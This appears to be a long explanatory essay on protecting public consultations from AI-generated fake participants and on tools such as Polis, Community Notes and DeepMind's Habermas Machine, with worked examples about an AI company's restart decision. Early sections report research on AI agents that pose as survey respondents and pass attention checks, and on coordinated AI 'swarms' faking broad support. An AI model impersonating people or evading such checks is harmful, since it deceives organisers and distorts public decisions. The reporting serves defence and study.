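Suppose 970 people vote on whether an AI company must pass an outside inspection before it restarts training, and the requirement passes by 495 to 475. Someone then adds 30 false votes against it, and it fails by 505 to 495. Only 3 per cent of the votes were false, and 21 would have been enough. A close result is easy to overturn because an attacker needs only one more false vote than the winner's lead.

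AI has made false votes cheap. In 2025, Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person and remembers its earlier answers. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, according to the abstract in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that adding 10 to 52 such responses, at five cents each, would have changed the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 US election. At that price, the 30 false votes would cost $1.50.

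Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested seven platforms. They first tried their checks on 211 people in person, and 2.4 per cent failed. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent at Prolific, a British survey company, to 41 per cent at a service using Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed were probably people who had pasted in text or looked up answers. The samples were also small, at 76 to 205 respondents per platform.

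A study funded by Prolific found less cause for concern. It flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The flagged answers were so poor that the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripts rather than modern chatbots. Outsiders can't check the detection tool, and Westwood declined to collaborate on the study, citing Prolific's financial interest. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific and another of whom has advised it, also argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger.

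Both sides mainly study people who want to earn money. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, describe survey participants who earn a few dollars by having an agent do the work. Zhang and colleagues did find one agent that passed every check its designer tried to beat, because the designer knew exactly what the checks were. They found it reassuring that the agent cost $6.23 per survey when the survey paid only $1. But someone trying to influence a law wouldn't need to make a profit, and 30 false votes at that price would cost only $187. The checks might not reveal that anything was wrong, because the 3 per cent of false votes in the example is close to the share of real people who failed them.

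False accounts can do more damage in a discussion than in a poll, because they can also write proposals and praise each other's proposals. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, use "swarm" for a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared aim and adapt to how people respond, with little human supervision. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from groups of invented personas that humans still largely direct. People are often influenced by what others seem to think, so Schroeder and colleagues worry that a swarm could sway them by making an idea appear to have support from opposed groups.

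This is largely a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues themselves note that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content from Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. But humans ran that operation, and AI would remove many of its limits. Software can search for coordinated accounts, but it could also flag members of a patients' group who submit a text the group suggested. Organisers must also distinguish false accounts from AI delegates that absent people have openly authorised.

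### What each check costs

Inviting people by post is the simplest defence against fake participants. The Pew Research Center picks home addresses at random and considers itself safe from mass AI fraud because nobody can sign up uninvited. If each letter contains a single-use code, an attacker who wants 30 votes must get hold of 30 letters. The organiser needs time for printing, delivery and reminders, and the method misses people without a fixed address. It also would not stop an invited person from pasting the questions into a chatbot.

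Checking names against official records is faster, but Mercer's results are discouraging. Only 49 per cent of his respondents agreed to give their name and address, and he could match 73 per cent of those to a voter file, a database of registered voters. He had to discard the other 64 per cent of the sample, and the remaining answers were slightly less accurate. People who refused to give their details seemed more honest than those who agreed, since 3 per cent of those who refused answered yes to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions, compared with 12 per cent of those who agreed. Some dishonest respondents had evidently supplied details that matched a real voter.

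Passport checks are stricter, but Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identification, and that activists and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely. An employee of the AI company under discussion might well need anonymity for the same reason.

Proof-of-personhood credentials are meant to solve this problem. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that someone is a real person and gives them a digital credential. The person's device can then prove to a platform that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. In a well-designed scheme, a credential always produces the same code on a given platform, which makes a second vote easy to spot. It produces a different code on every other platform, so nobody can link the person's accounts. People can still sell their credentials or have them stolen, and Schroeder and colleagues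 suggest periodic rechecks. If the issuer scans faces or eyes, it also holds sensitive data. Issuers can also decide who counts as a participant, or create credentials for people who don't exist.

Organisers can also talk to each participant live. A voice alone proves little, because it can be faked. In 2024, robocalls with a fake Joe Biden voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*). Video is harder to fake convincingly, though probably not for long. A ten-minute call with each of 200 panel members takes about 33 hours of staff time, which is manageable. For a million people, it would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 90 years of full-time work for one person. Video calls also exclude people without a good connection or a private room.

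Even perfect identity checks wouldn't show how much thought went into a contribution. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that officials often treat well-written comments as a sign that people care about an issue. Good writing becomes weak evidence of this once everyone can have AI write for them.

For the AI restart decision, organisers could fill the 200 panel places by post and confirm each person with a short call. They could also invite everyone else to contribute online with lighter checks, as long as they never add the online votes to the panel's. They should publish how many online votes look suspicious and claim a majority only if the lead is larger than that number. With 1,000 online votes, the winner would need at least 531 if 6 per cent look suspicious, and at least 706 if 41 per cent do.

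### Languages and access

A process across several countries needs a rule for dividing the places. Suppose three countries with 80 million, 10 million and 500,000 people share 200 places. Dividing them by population gives the countries 177, 22 and 1, which would leave the smallest country unrepresented if its only member fell ill. If each country gets about 67, a resident of the smallest is 160 times as likely to be chosen as a resident of the largest. Organisers could guarantee every country ten places for the discussion and then weight the votes by population.

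Translation can change the meaning of a question. In German and Spanish, the same word can mean both "safety" and "security", so if organisers ask what would show that an AI system is safe, some participants may think about accidents and others about hackers. A second translator who has not seen the original question should therefore translate it back into the original language, so that organisers can compare the two versions before anyone votes.

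Software makes translation affordable on a scale that human interpreters can't match. In a study of 50 participation projects in 22 countries, the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) describes automated translation as one of the most widespread uses of AI, but also warns of new forms of digital exclusion. With 24 languages, there are 276 pairs to check. Translating everything through English cuts that to 23, but then any mistake in the English version carries over into all the other languages. Errors will probably be most common in languages with little text for models to learn from, and speakers of these languages are already a small minority in most samples.

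Access also means letting people take part without a screen. In Pew's 2026 survey, 286 of the 9,750 respondents (3 per cent) answered by phone, and interviewers offered Spanish as well as English. A share that small overturned the vote on inspections. Deaf participants need captions or sign-language interpreters, blind participants need documents that work with a screen reader, and people with learning disabilities may need a simpler briefing and more time. Organisers should ask about these needs in the invitation, because a fourteen-day process leaves only a day or two between drawing the panel and the first session.

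## Mapping opinion with short statements and votes

On days 6 and 7 of the fourteen-day plan, panel members spend an hour online proposing conditions for the AI company's restart and voting on each other's proposals. If 2,000 of them propose one condition each, nobody can read them all, but the organisers still need to know which conditions have support and from whom. Opinion-mapping tools solve this problem by having each person vote on only a small share of the statements.

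Polis, the best-known tool of this kind, dates from 2012 and is open source, so anyone can run a copy. Its users include vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project that consults the public on new rules, and the AI company Anthropic, which collected principles for a language model for its Collective Constitutional AI project. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who helped build the method, explain it in *Polis*. Gelauff (2026) examined the votes from 119 Polis conversations to see how the tool behaves in practice, and reported the results in *It Takes Three to Converse*.

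### From statements to a map

The convener writes a prompt and some seed statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on. The median conversation in Gelauff's collection had 23 seeds. For the restart decision, a seed statement might be "Outside inspectors should test the company's containment before training restarts." Polis shows each participant one statement at a time to vote on with agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's. Small and colleagues left out replies because threads make it easier to drag a discussion off topic. Under strict moderation, a new statement appears only after the convener approves it. Otherwise it appears at once, and the convener can remove it later.

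The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are usually empty, because few people vote on every statement. To draw a map, Polis fills each gap with the average of the votes that the statement received. If 60 people agreed with a statement, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, everyone who didn't vote on it gets 0.4. Polis leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, because a row made up mostly of averages is weak evidence of that person's views.

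With 200 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 200 dimensions. Polis reduces these to two with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which people's votes differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. People who vote alike end up close together. Those who voted on few statements land too near the centre, so Polis multiplies their distance from it by √(*C* / *C*<sub>p</sub>), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*<sub>p</sub> is the number the person voted on. For someone who voted on 50 of 200 statements, the distance doubles.

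The flat map loses a lot of information. In vTaiwan's conversation about Uber, the two dimensions captured about 28 per cent of the variation in people's votes. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, also notes that the technique isn't designed for yes-or-no data.

Polis then looks for groups of nearby points using k-means clustering. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. To save computing time, Polis first makes 100 small clusters and then tries combining them into two, three, four or five groups. It picks the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which compares how close people are to their own group with how close they are to the next one. Polis switches to a new number only after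 it has scored best four times in a row, so that the display doesn't keep changing. Polis always shows at least two groups, even if opinion hardly divides.

Meanwhile, the software has to choose which statement each person sees next. It draws one at random, with chances proportional to this priority score:

[*P*<sub>agree</sub> × (1 − *P*<sub>pass</sub>) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2<sup>3 − *N*/5</sup>)]²

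Here *P*<sub>agree</sub> and *P*<sub>pass</sub> are the estimated shares of voters who agree and pass, *E* measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map, and *N* is the number of votes it has received. The last bracket is 9 for a statement with no votes, 5 after five votes and 3 after ten, which gives new statements a chance to collect votes.

The formula also strongly favours statements that people agree with. If two statements separate people equally, but everyone agreed with one and rejected the other, Gelauff calculates that the first has 121 times the priority of the second after ten votes and 961 times after 30. A programming error switched this system off from March 2025 to July 2026 and made every statement equally likely to appear, so results from that period aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

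### Agreement across groups

Once Polis has found groups, it can look for statements that have support in all of them. Small and colleagues call their measure group-aware consensus, though it now usually goes by the name of group-informed consensus. For each group *g* and statement *c*, Polis estimates the share who agree:

*P*(*g*, *c*) = (1 + agree votes in *g*) / (2 + all votes in *g*)

It then multiplies all the groups' shares together. The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate, so a statement with no votes starts at one half.

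Suppose 100 people want strict conditions for the restart, 50 worry more about delay, and everyone votes on two statements. Statement A would keep the company's training on hold until an official inquiry finishes. Statement B would require outside inspectors to test the company's containment before training restarts.

| Statement | Agree in group of 100 | Agree in group of 50 | Total | Group-informed consensus |
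|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 110 of 150 (73%) | 91/102 × 21/52 = 0.36 |
| B | 70 | 35 | 105 of 150 (70%) | 71/102 × 36/52 = 0.48 |

A has the higher total, but B has the higher product. Because the formula multiplies the shares, weak support in one group lowers the whole score. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also counts the group of 50 as heavily as the group of 100, so each member of the smaller group has more influence. A convener who ranks statements this way gives up some political equality for broader support, and should tell participants so before they vote.

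Polis uses the same estimates to describe what sets each group apart. For each statement, it divides the share who agree inside the group by the share who agree outside it. For the group of 100, this ratio is 2.2 for statement A and almost exactly 1 for statement B, so Polis would present A as typical of that group.

A statement that every group rejects gets a consensus score close to zero, although that agreement may be just what a regulator needs to know about. To find these statements, an organiser has to repeat the calculation with disagree votes.

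### Predicted votes and a line instead of groups

Polis fills in missing votes with averages to draw its map, but it counts only the votes people actually cast on each statement. Remesh, a commercial platform for live "collective dialogues", relies much more on estimates. A moderator asks everyone an open question at once. Each person types an answer and votes on a handful of other people's answers, and software predicts how they would have voted on the rest. If 1,000 people each write one answer and vote on 15, they cast 15,000 of a million possible votes, and the software predicts the other 98.5 per cent.

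Predicting missing votes produces results within a live session, and answers that few people saw can still be compared with the others. The predictions are probably least reliable for people with unusual combinations of views, because the software has few similar people to learn from. An organiser can check this by hiding some real votes from the software and measuring how well it predicts them for each minority that matters to the decision. The report should also give the number of real votes next to every predicted percentage.

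Community Notes, on the social network X, doesn't pose questions at all. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. In place of separate groups, the basic model puts every rater and every note on a line and estimates each rating as

rating ≈ *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>

where *μ* is a baseline, *i*<sub>u</sub> is how generous the rater generally is, and *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub> are the positions of the rater and the note on the line. The remaining term, *i*<sub>n</sub>, is the note's appeal after allowing for which side people are on. The software searches for the values that best reproduce the ratings people actually gave, a technique called matrix factorisation. X shows a note widely only if its *i*<sub>n</sub> is high enough.

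In the restart example, suppose the group of 100 is at +1 on the line and the group of 50 is at −1, with a baseline of 0.5 and no difference in generosity. Statement A has 90 per cent support in one group and 40 per cent in the other, which fits *i*<sub>n</sub> = 0.15 and *f*<sub>n</sub> = 0.25. Statement B has 70 per cent in both, which fits *i*<sub>n</sub> = 0.20 and *f*<sub>n</sub> = 0. B wins again because the software attributes part of A's popularity to one side liking it. The real system also penalises large values, so its numbers would differ somewhat.

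Polis's consensus score and Community Notes both use bridging, which means ranking statements by their support across opposed groups instead of their total support. Community Notes places people along a line, so it can represent moderates, whom Polis must assign wholly to one group or another. But if the line runs from the political left to the right, it may miss a disagreement between people in cities and people in the countryside.

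### Sorting statements with language models

Polis's calculations don't use the wording of the statements, so the software works in any language, but the convener still has to read the statements. Darshana Narayanan of the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, describes getting through thousands of lines of text as a painful and sometimes costly bottleneck in the Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*.

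Language models now do much of this work. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, uses the Gemini model to assign statements to topics and subtopics and then summarise each topic. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) found that the limit on how much text a model could take in at once significantly affected the quality of the results. This limit matters less now that the largest models can take in four thousand statements of the maximum length, or about 100,000 words, at once.

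A model can still put a statement under the wrong topic or leave out an objection that only a few people raised, and the summary will read just as smoothly. An organiser can have people check a random sample of the sorted statements. If they find 10 mistakes in 200 statements, the error rate is about 5 per cent, give or take 3 points. Ordinary code should calculate the percentages, and each sentence of the summary should link to the statements behind it.

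### Bowling Green

Warren County, Kentucky, used both tools in 2025 to prepare a 25-year plan. StateScoop reports that the area around Bowling Green, its main city, has 150,000 people and may gain another 75,000 by 2050. The organisers started the online conversation with statements from working groups on subjects such as housing and education, then invited the public to vote and add ideas.

According to the organisers' own report, Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 residents voted 1,034,868 times between February 14 and March 17, an average of 131 votes each. That is about four times the figure for the median conversation in Gelauff's collection. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports 3,940 ideas, so residents cast 3.3 per cent of about 31 million possible votes, or an average of 263 per idea.

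Moderators had a large influence on the list. A week before the end, Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that people had submitted about 5,500 statements and that nearly 3,500 remained after moderators removed the others, mainly for redundancy. Sensemaker later sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, according to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). The largest subtopics were entertainment venues (330 ideas), community pride and image (237), and roads and traffic (209). These counts don't measure demand, because 500 requests for the same pavement would count as one idea if moderators removed the duplicates.

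The report picks out several subjects that came up often, including walkability, grocery stores, flooding, traffic on Scottsville Road and a link between downtown and the riverfront. It marks every AI-written summary with an asterisk and advises readers to verify the conclusions before using them to make decisions. The organisers published the full data, so readers can check them.

PBS reported nearly 8,000 participants, or about 10 per cent of Bowling Green's residents. But the whole county could take part, and the share of the area's 150,000 people is about 5 per cent. The organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can check whether renters or immigrants were underrepresented, or give their votes more weight to correct for this. Polis normally recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who cleared theirs could be counted twice. Jigsaw calls the exercise the largest town hall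 in American history, which is true only if a month of individual voting on a website counts as a town hall.

Organisers can avoid some of these problems by recruiting participants themselves. In *Polis 2.0*, Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill used quotas to recruit more than 1,000 Americans for a conversation about AI. Participants cast an average of 77 votes each. According to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*, Bowling Green inspired We the People, a conversation among about 2,500 Americans, with every congressional district represented.

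### Finland

Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, ran a four-week national conversation from September 15, 2023, about the direction the country should take. Sitra's *What do you think, Finland?* reports that 18,000 people took part, anonymously and without logging in. The software sorted participants into two groups, which Sitra named reformers and preservers. The groups differed most on free speech, racism, gender and drug policy, but agreed on up to 40 per cent of the statements, such as those in favour of physical activity and sustainable consumption.

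Sitra's conclusion that Finns agree more than heated media debates suggest may well be right, but the 40 per cent figure is weak evidence for it, because the figure depends on which statements were on the list. Adding ten statements in praise of exercise would have raised the figure without changing anyone's opinion.

Sitra's *Summary* of a second conversation, held in September 2025 on the use of AI in public services, gives fuller numbers. On the platform, by then called Voxit, 6,429 people cast 352,929 votes on 194 statements, an average of about 1,800 per statement. They filled 28 per cent of the table, far more than in Bowling Green. The difference is largely due to moderation, which also gave the organisers more control over the agenda. Participants proposed more than 560 statements, and the organisers accepted 171 and added 23 of their own. They rejected many about AI's effects on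 society and democracy to keep the conversation on public services, although participants would have liked to discuss these effects more.

The platform put 3,799 people in an "AI-cautious" group and 868 in an "AI-positive" one. The rest had voted on too few statements. Two of the results, with totals and scores calculated here from Sitra's percentages, repeat the pattern of statements A and B:

| Statement, in brief | AI-positive | AI-cautious | Both groups together | Group-informed consensus |
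|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI must not make decisions affecting livelihood, legal protection or health | 45% | 90% | 77% | 0.40 |
| Prefer European language models to Chinese and American ones | 78% | 75% | 76% | 0.58 |

The ban has slightly more total support, but the preference for European models has a much higher consensus score, because the score gives the group of 868 the same weight as the group of 3,799. Organisers should publish both rankings, since a ministry that saw only the consensus ranking might overlook a limit on AI that nine in ten of the larger group wanted.

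### Biased seeds and thin votes

Seed statements can tilt a conversation because they influence from the start what people think it is about. This is hard to detect afterwards because there are no votes on the statements that were left out. One warning sign is participants repeatedly submitting an idea that the seeds omitted. Gelauff found, however, that conveners don't usually choose seeds just to please people. Disagreement made up 29.4 per cent of the votes on opening seeds, compared with 17 per cent of the votes on participants' statements.

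One remedy is to get the seeds from the public. According to *Results*, organisers in Edmonds held two workshops of about 30 people each and turned their comments into the first statements, though the opinions of people who attend workshops may skew the seeds. For the restart decision, the regulator could ask the company, the firms it attacked and independent researchers to write ten seeds each.

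People who vote early don't see statements added later unless they come back, and only about 8.5 per cent of participants in Gelauff's data demonstrably did. The smoothing in the consensus formula gives less protection than it seems to against high scores based on few votes. If two people in each of two groups see a new statement and all four agree, it scores 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.56, which puts it ahead of statement B, which 105 of 150 people support.

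Sitra dealt with this by dropping about 15 late statements and analysing only statements on which at least a fifth of each group had voted. This avoids false findings but discards late ideas. In the fourteen-day plan, organisers could accept new conditions only on day 6 and keep day 7 for voting. If 400 conditions remained after they removed duplicates, and 2,000 people each voted on a random 60, each condition would get about 300 votes, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

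They should also let people see the end of their own list of statements. In conversations with few enough statements to finish, the median participant voted on 93 per cent of them and cast 33 votes in the first session. In open-ended conversations, the median participant voted on 15 per cent and cast 27 votes in the same amount of time. Gelauff suspects that people try to finish when they can, though the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment.

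### Groups that depend on the method

Polis starts each update of its map from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups matched the published number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. In Finland, an analyst using a different method found three groups where the platform had found two. Neither answer is necessarily wrong, but the division in a headline such as "Finland is split into two camps" is partly a product of the software.

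The number of groups can also change which statement wins. Suppose the software splits the group of 100 in the restart example into groups of 60 and 40. Of the 90 people who agreed with statement A, 54 are in the group of 60 and 36 are in the group of 40. All 60 people in the larger group agreed with statement B, but only 10 in the smaller group did. A now scores 0.32 and B scores 0.18, so A wins even though no votes changed.

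Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after voting closes. They could calculate consensus scores with participants divided into two, three, four and five groups, and describe a statement as common ground only if it scores well in all four cases. Grossi notes that standard clustering can leave some people far from the centre of their own group, and points to alternatives designed to represent everyone more fairly. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which people felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory, the study of voting rules, than by Polis's summary.

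### Easy agreement and missing reasons

On Polis, 82 per cent of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. An earlier Polis conversation with over 2,000 people in Bowling Green found broad agreement about traffic, education and job training, according to *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report*. A government can welcome some popular statements without having to do anything difficult. For example, the most popular statement in Finland's AI conversation, with 97 per cent support, was that under-18s should also learn to search for information without AI.

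Statements often win wide support because they don't mention a trade-off. "Improve the roads" will get more support than "raise property tax to improve the roads", and an organiser can ask participants to write statements like the second. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that how much an issue matters to people is critical to meaningful consensus, and Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark a statement as important to them. Some statements win wide support despite a trade-off. In Finland, 69 per cent of the AI-positive group and 95 per cent of the AI-cautious group opposed introducing AI tools in public services without a thorough assessment of benefits and risks. Requiring that assessment would delay projects that many AI-positive people want.

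The complaint that participants don't exchange reasons is harder to answer. McKinney and Chwalisz reject Polis on its own as deliberation for this reason, and Gelauff's usage data, in which the median first session lasted about four minutes, support them. A participant may find an argument in a statement but can't ask its author what they meant, and nobody has to explain a vote.

The best reply is to use the map to prepare a discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how organisers in Taiwan took divisive statements from a Polis conversation about AI regulation, arranged them in a decision tree and had people deliberate on them in structured sessions. The restart panel could do the same on day 11. It would spend little time on inspections if both groups already supported them, and would ask people on each side of the dispute over the official inquiry to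 explain what they feared.

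## Drafting shared statements with an AI mediator

After such a discussion, the restart panel still needs a text that the regulator can act on. Two hundred people can vote on conditions, but they can't write a paragraph together, and anyone who writes it for them can add their own views without the group noticing. An AI mediator can draft this group statement, a text offered as the group's shared position.

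The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, is the main example of an AI mediator. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German theorist who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They modelled the machine on caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each person privately before proposing something that everyone might accept.

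### How the machine writes a statement

In most of the experiments, groups of about five people considered three questions in an hour, without discussing them with one another. For each question, participants had five minutes to write their opinion in 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons. The average opinion was 65 words long.

A language model then wrote 16 candidate statements based on the group's opinions. The model was a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that the researchers had trained further on statements earlier participants had rated highly.

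A second, much smaller model predicted how each person would rank the 16 candidates, judging by what that person had written. It gave every candidate a score *r* for each person. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula that the researchers used to train it, the chance that someone prefers statement *x* to statement *y* is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>x</sub> − *r*<sub>y</sub>)</sup>).

The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if *x* is one point ahead, and 88 per cent if *x* is two points ahead. The model learned to assign these scores from earlier participants' rankings.

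The software turned each person's predicted scores into a ranking and held a simulated election in which every ranking counted equally. It repeated the process to produce several winning statements. The participants then ranked these statements themselves, and a real election decided which one the group would discuss further.

Next, each participant wrote a private critique of the winning statement. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write revised versions, which the participants also ranked. Finally, they chose between the original winning statement and the top-ranked revision.

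*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences instead of collecting them. This saves people a lot of reading, because the statements averaged 126 words and ranking 16 of them would mean reading about 2,000 words, several times per question. According to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues, the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

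### Resolving a circle of preferences

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which can pick a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose the nine people who disagreed about who should approve the restart rank three draft statements, which recommend the regulator (A), the minister (B) and the company's board (C). As before, A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

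The method compares two statements by looking for chains of victories that lead from one to the other. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory. A lost to C directly, but A beat B with six votes and B beat C with seven, so the chain from A to C has a strength of six. The strongest chain from C to A is C's direct victory, with a strength of five, so A ranks above C.

| Pair | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain the other way | Ranked higher |
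|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B: 6 | B beats C, C beats A: 5 | A |
| A and C | A beats B, B beats C: 6 | C beats A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B beats C: 7 | C beats A, A beats B: 5 | B |

The regulator wins, followed by the minister and then the board, even though the nine people prefer the board to the regulator by 5 to 4. When three options beat each other in a circle, the method in effect ignores the narrowest victory, which here is the board's win over the regulator.

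The Schulze method also works when some statements are nearly identical, as will probably happen when a language model is asked for 16. If the model writes two versions of the regulator statement and A's four supporters split evenly between them, the minister statement would win on first choices alone, with three votes to two for each of the others. Under the Schulze method, one of the two regulator statements still wins.

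### What the experiments found

The researchers collected their data between January and August 2023, so the results describe a model that is now several generations old.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. These mediators were amateurs, but they received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, which is a modest lead, and an experienced facilitator might have done better than the amateurs. The machine's statements were also about 20 words longer, and length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers corrected for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative,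 but saw no difference in how fairly the machine and the human mediators summarised the opinions.

In three sets of groups with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the statement revised in response to their critiques to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might simply have liked a text they had worked on, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which 245 people wrote critiques and then ranked statements, only some of which took the critiques into account. Participants ranked the statements that did so higher.

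The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. Before and after the discussions, they asked participants whether they agreed with positions such as "Taxes are too high", then calculated the gap between the percentages on each side. In a group of five, a 3 to 2 split is a gap of 20 percentage points and a 4 to 1 split is a gap of 60, so one person joining the majority can add 40 points. The average gap grew by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. In one of the three sets, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

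Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their groups didn't become less divided. This suggests that the shared statements reduced division in the mediated groups. It may not matter much whether a machine writes the statement, because an exploratory analysis found similar movement when the human mediator's statement won. Less division isn't always an improvement. Participants may have found a good argument in the statement, or they may have gone along with a fluent text presented as the group's view.

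Minority opinions had more influence on the statements after the critiques. The researchers measured this with software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which let them place every opinion and statement on a line from "no" to "yes". Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the original statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. If the majority is at +1 on the line and the minority at −1, this change moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28. The researchers suggest that the minority criticised the first statement because it appealed to the majority.

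At a weight of 36 per cent, each person in the minority had about 1.4 times as much influence on the text as each person in the majority. Polis's consensus score also gives smaller groups extra influence, but with Polis an organiser can calculate how much in advance. The measure behind the 36 per cent figure is rough, since an opinion's place on the line explained only 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. Although the text moved towards the minority, people's own views moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

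Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, so the researchers also tested the machine on a more representative group of 200 people, who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, selected them. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Groups again became less divided, and on five questions opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change.

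The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements caused these shifts. But the participants heard no experts, so the exercise tested only part of what a citizens' assembly does. The researchers had also screened the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, and no government was waiting for the answers.

Training the model for this task seems to have been important. The modified Chinchilla did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was only given instructions. Both are now out of date, so an organiser should repeat the comparison with current models. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues cites early evidence that a similar system can improve Community Notes on X.

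### From five people to a thousand

The same paper considers how the machine could serve 1,000 people. The direct approach is to give the model every opinion at once. At 65 words each, that is 65,000 words, which a current model can easily read. The second model would make 16,000 predictions, one for each person and candidate statement, which is also manageable. But no participant has time to compare the statement with 65,000 words of opinions, so an important omission could go unnoticed.

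Tessler and colleagues therefore propose working in stages. The organiser would divide the 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would help each table agree on a statement. It would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, producing ten statements, and finally merge those into one. The machine would write 111 final statements instead of one. Participants could check their own table's statement against ten opinions (about 650 words) and the next statement against ten table statements (about 1,260 words).

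This is a proposal. The 2024 experiments tested groups of up to five, so even the first stage would involve groups twice as large.

Working in stages could also distort the result. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every statement followed the majority of whatever went into it, even though the AI mediator is supposed to write compromises. If six out of ten people held a view at six out of ten tables in six out of ten clusters, that view would win with the support of only 216 people out of 1,000. This pattern is very unlikely if organisers seat people at random, but it could happen if they group tables by town or political party.

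Unusual concerns may also be lost. If each of three stages has an 80 per cent chance of keeping a point that only one person raised, the point has only a 51 per cent chance of reaching the final statement. Organisers could publish a list of what each stage left out and let participants ask for points to be restored.

They would also need to decide who ranks and criticises the later statements. If everyone does it, each person has to come back three times. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes that AI delegates do this work, observes that AI mediators save effort for the organiser but not for the participants.

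### Several statements instead of one

If a group is deeply divided, a single statement may hide its disagreements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that instead produces a slate of statements, each representing a different part of the group.

The procedure uses a language model to estimate how well a given statement would express a particular person's view, and to find the statement that would best satisfy some number of people within a larger group. A statement for just one person can be tailored to them, but one for the whole group has to be acceptable to everyone and will probably be bland.

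Suppose 100 people need a slate of five statements, so each statement should represent 20 of them. The model writes the statement that would best satisfy some group of 20. The procedure assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, then repeats both steps with the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

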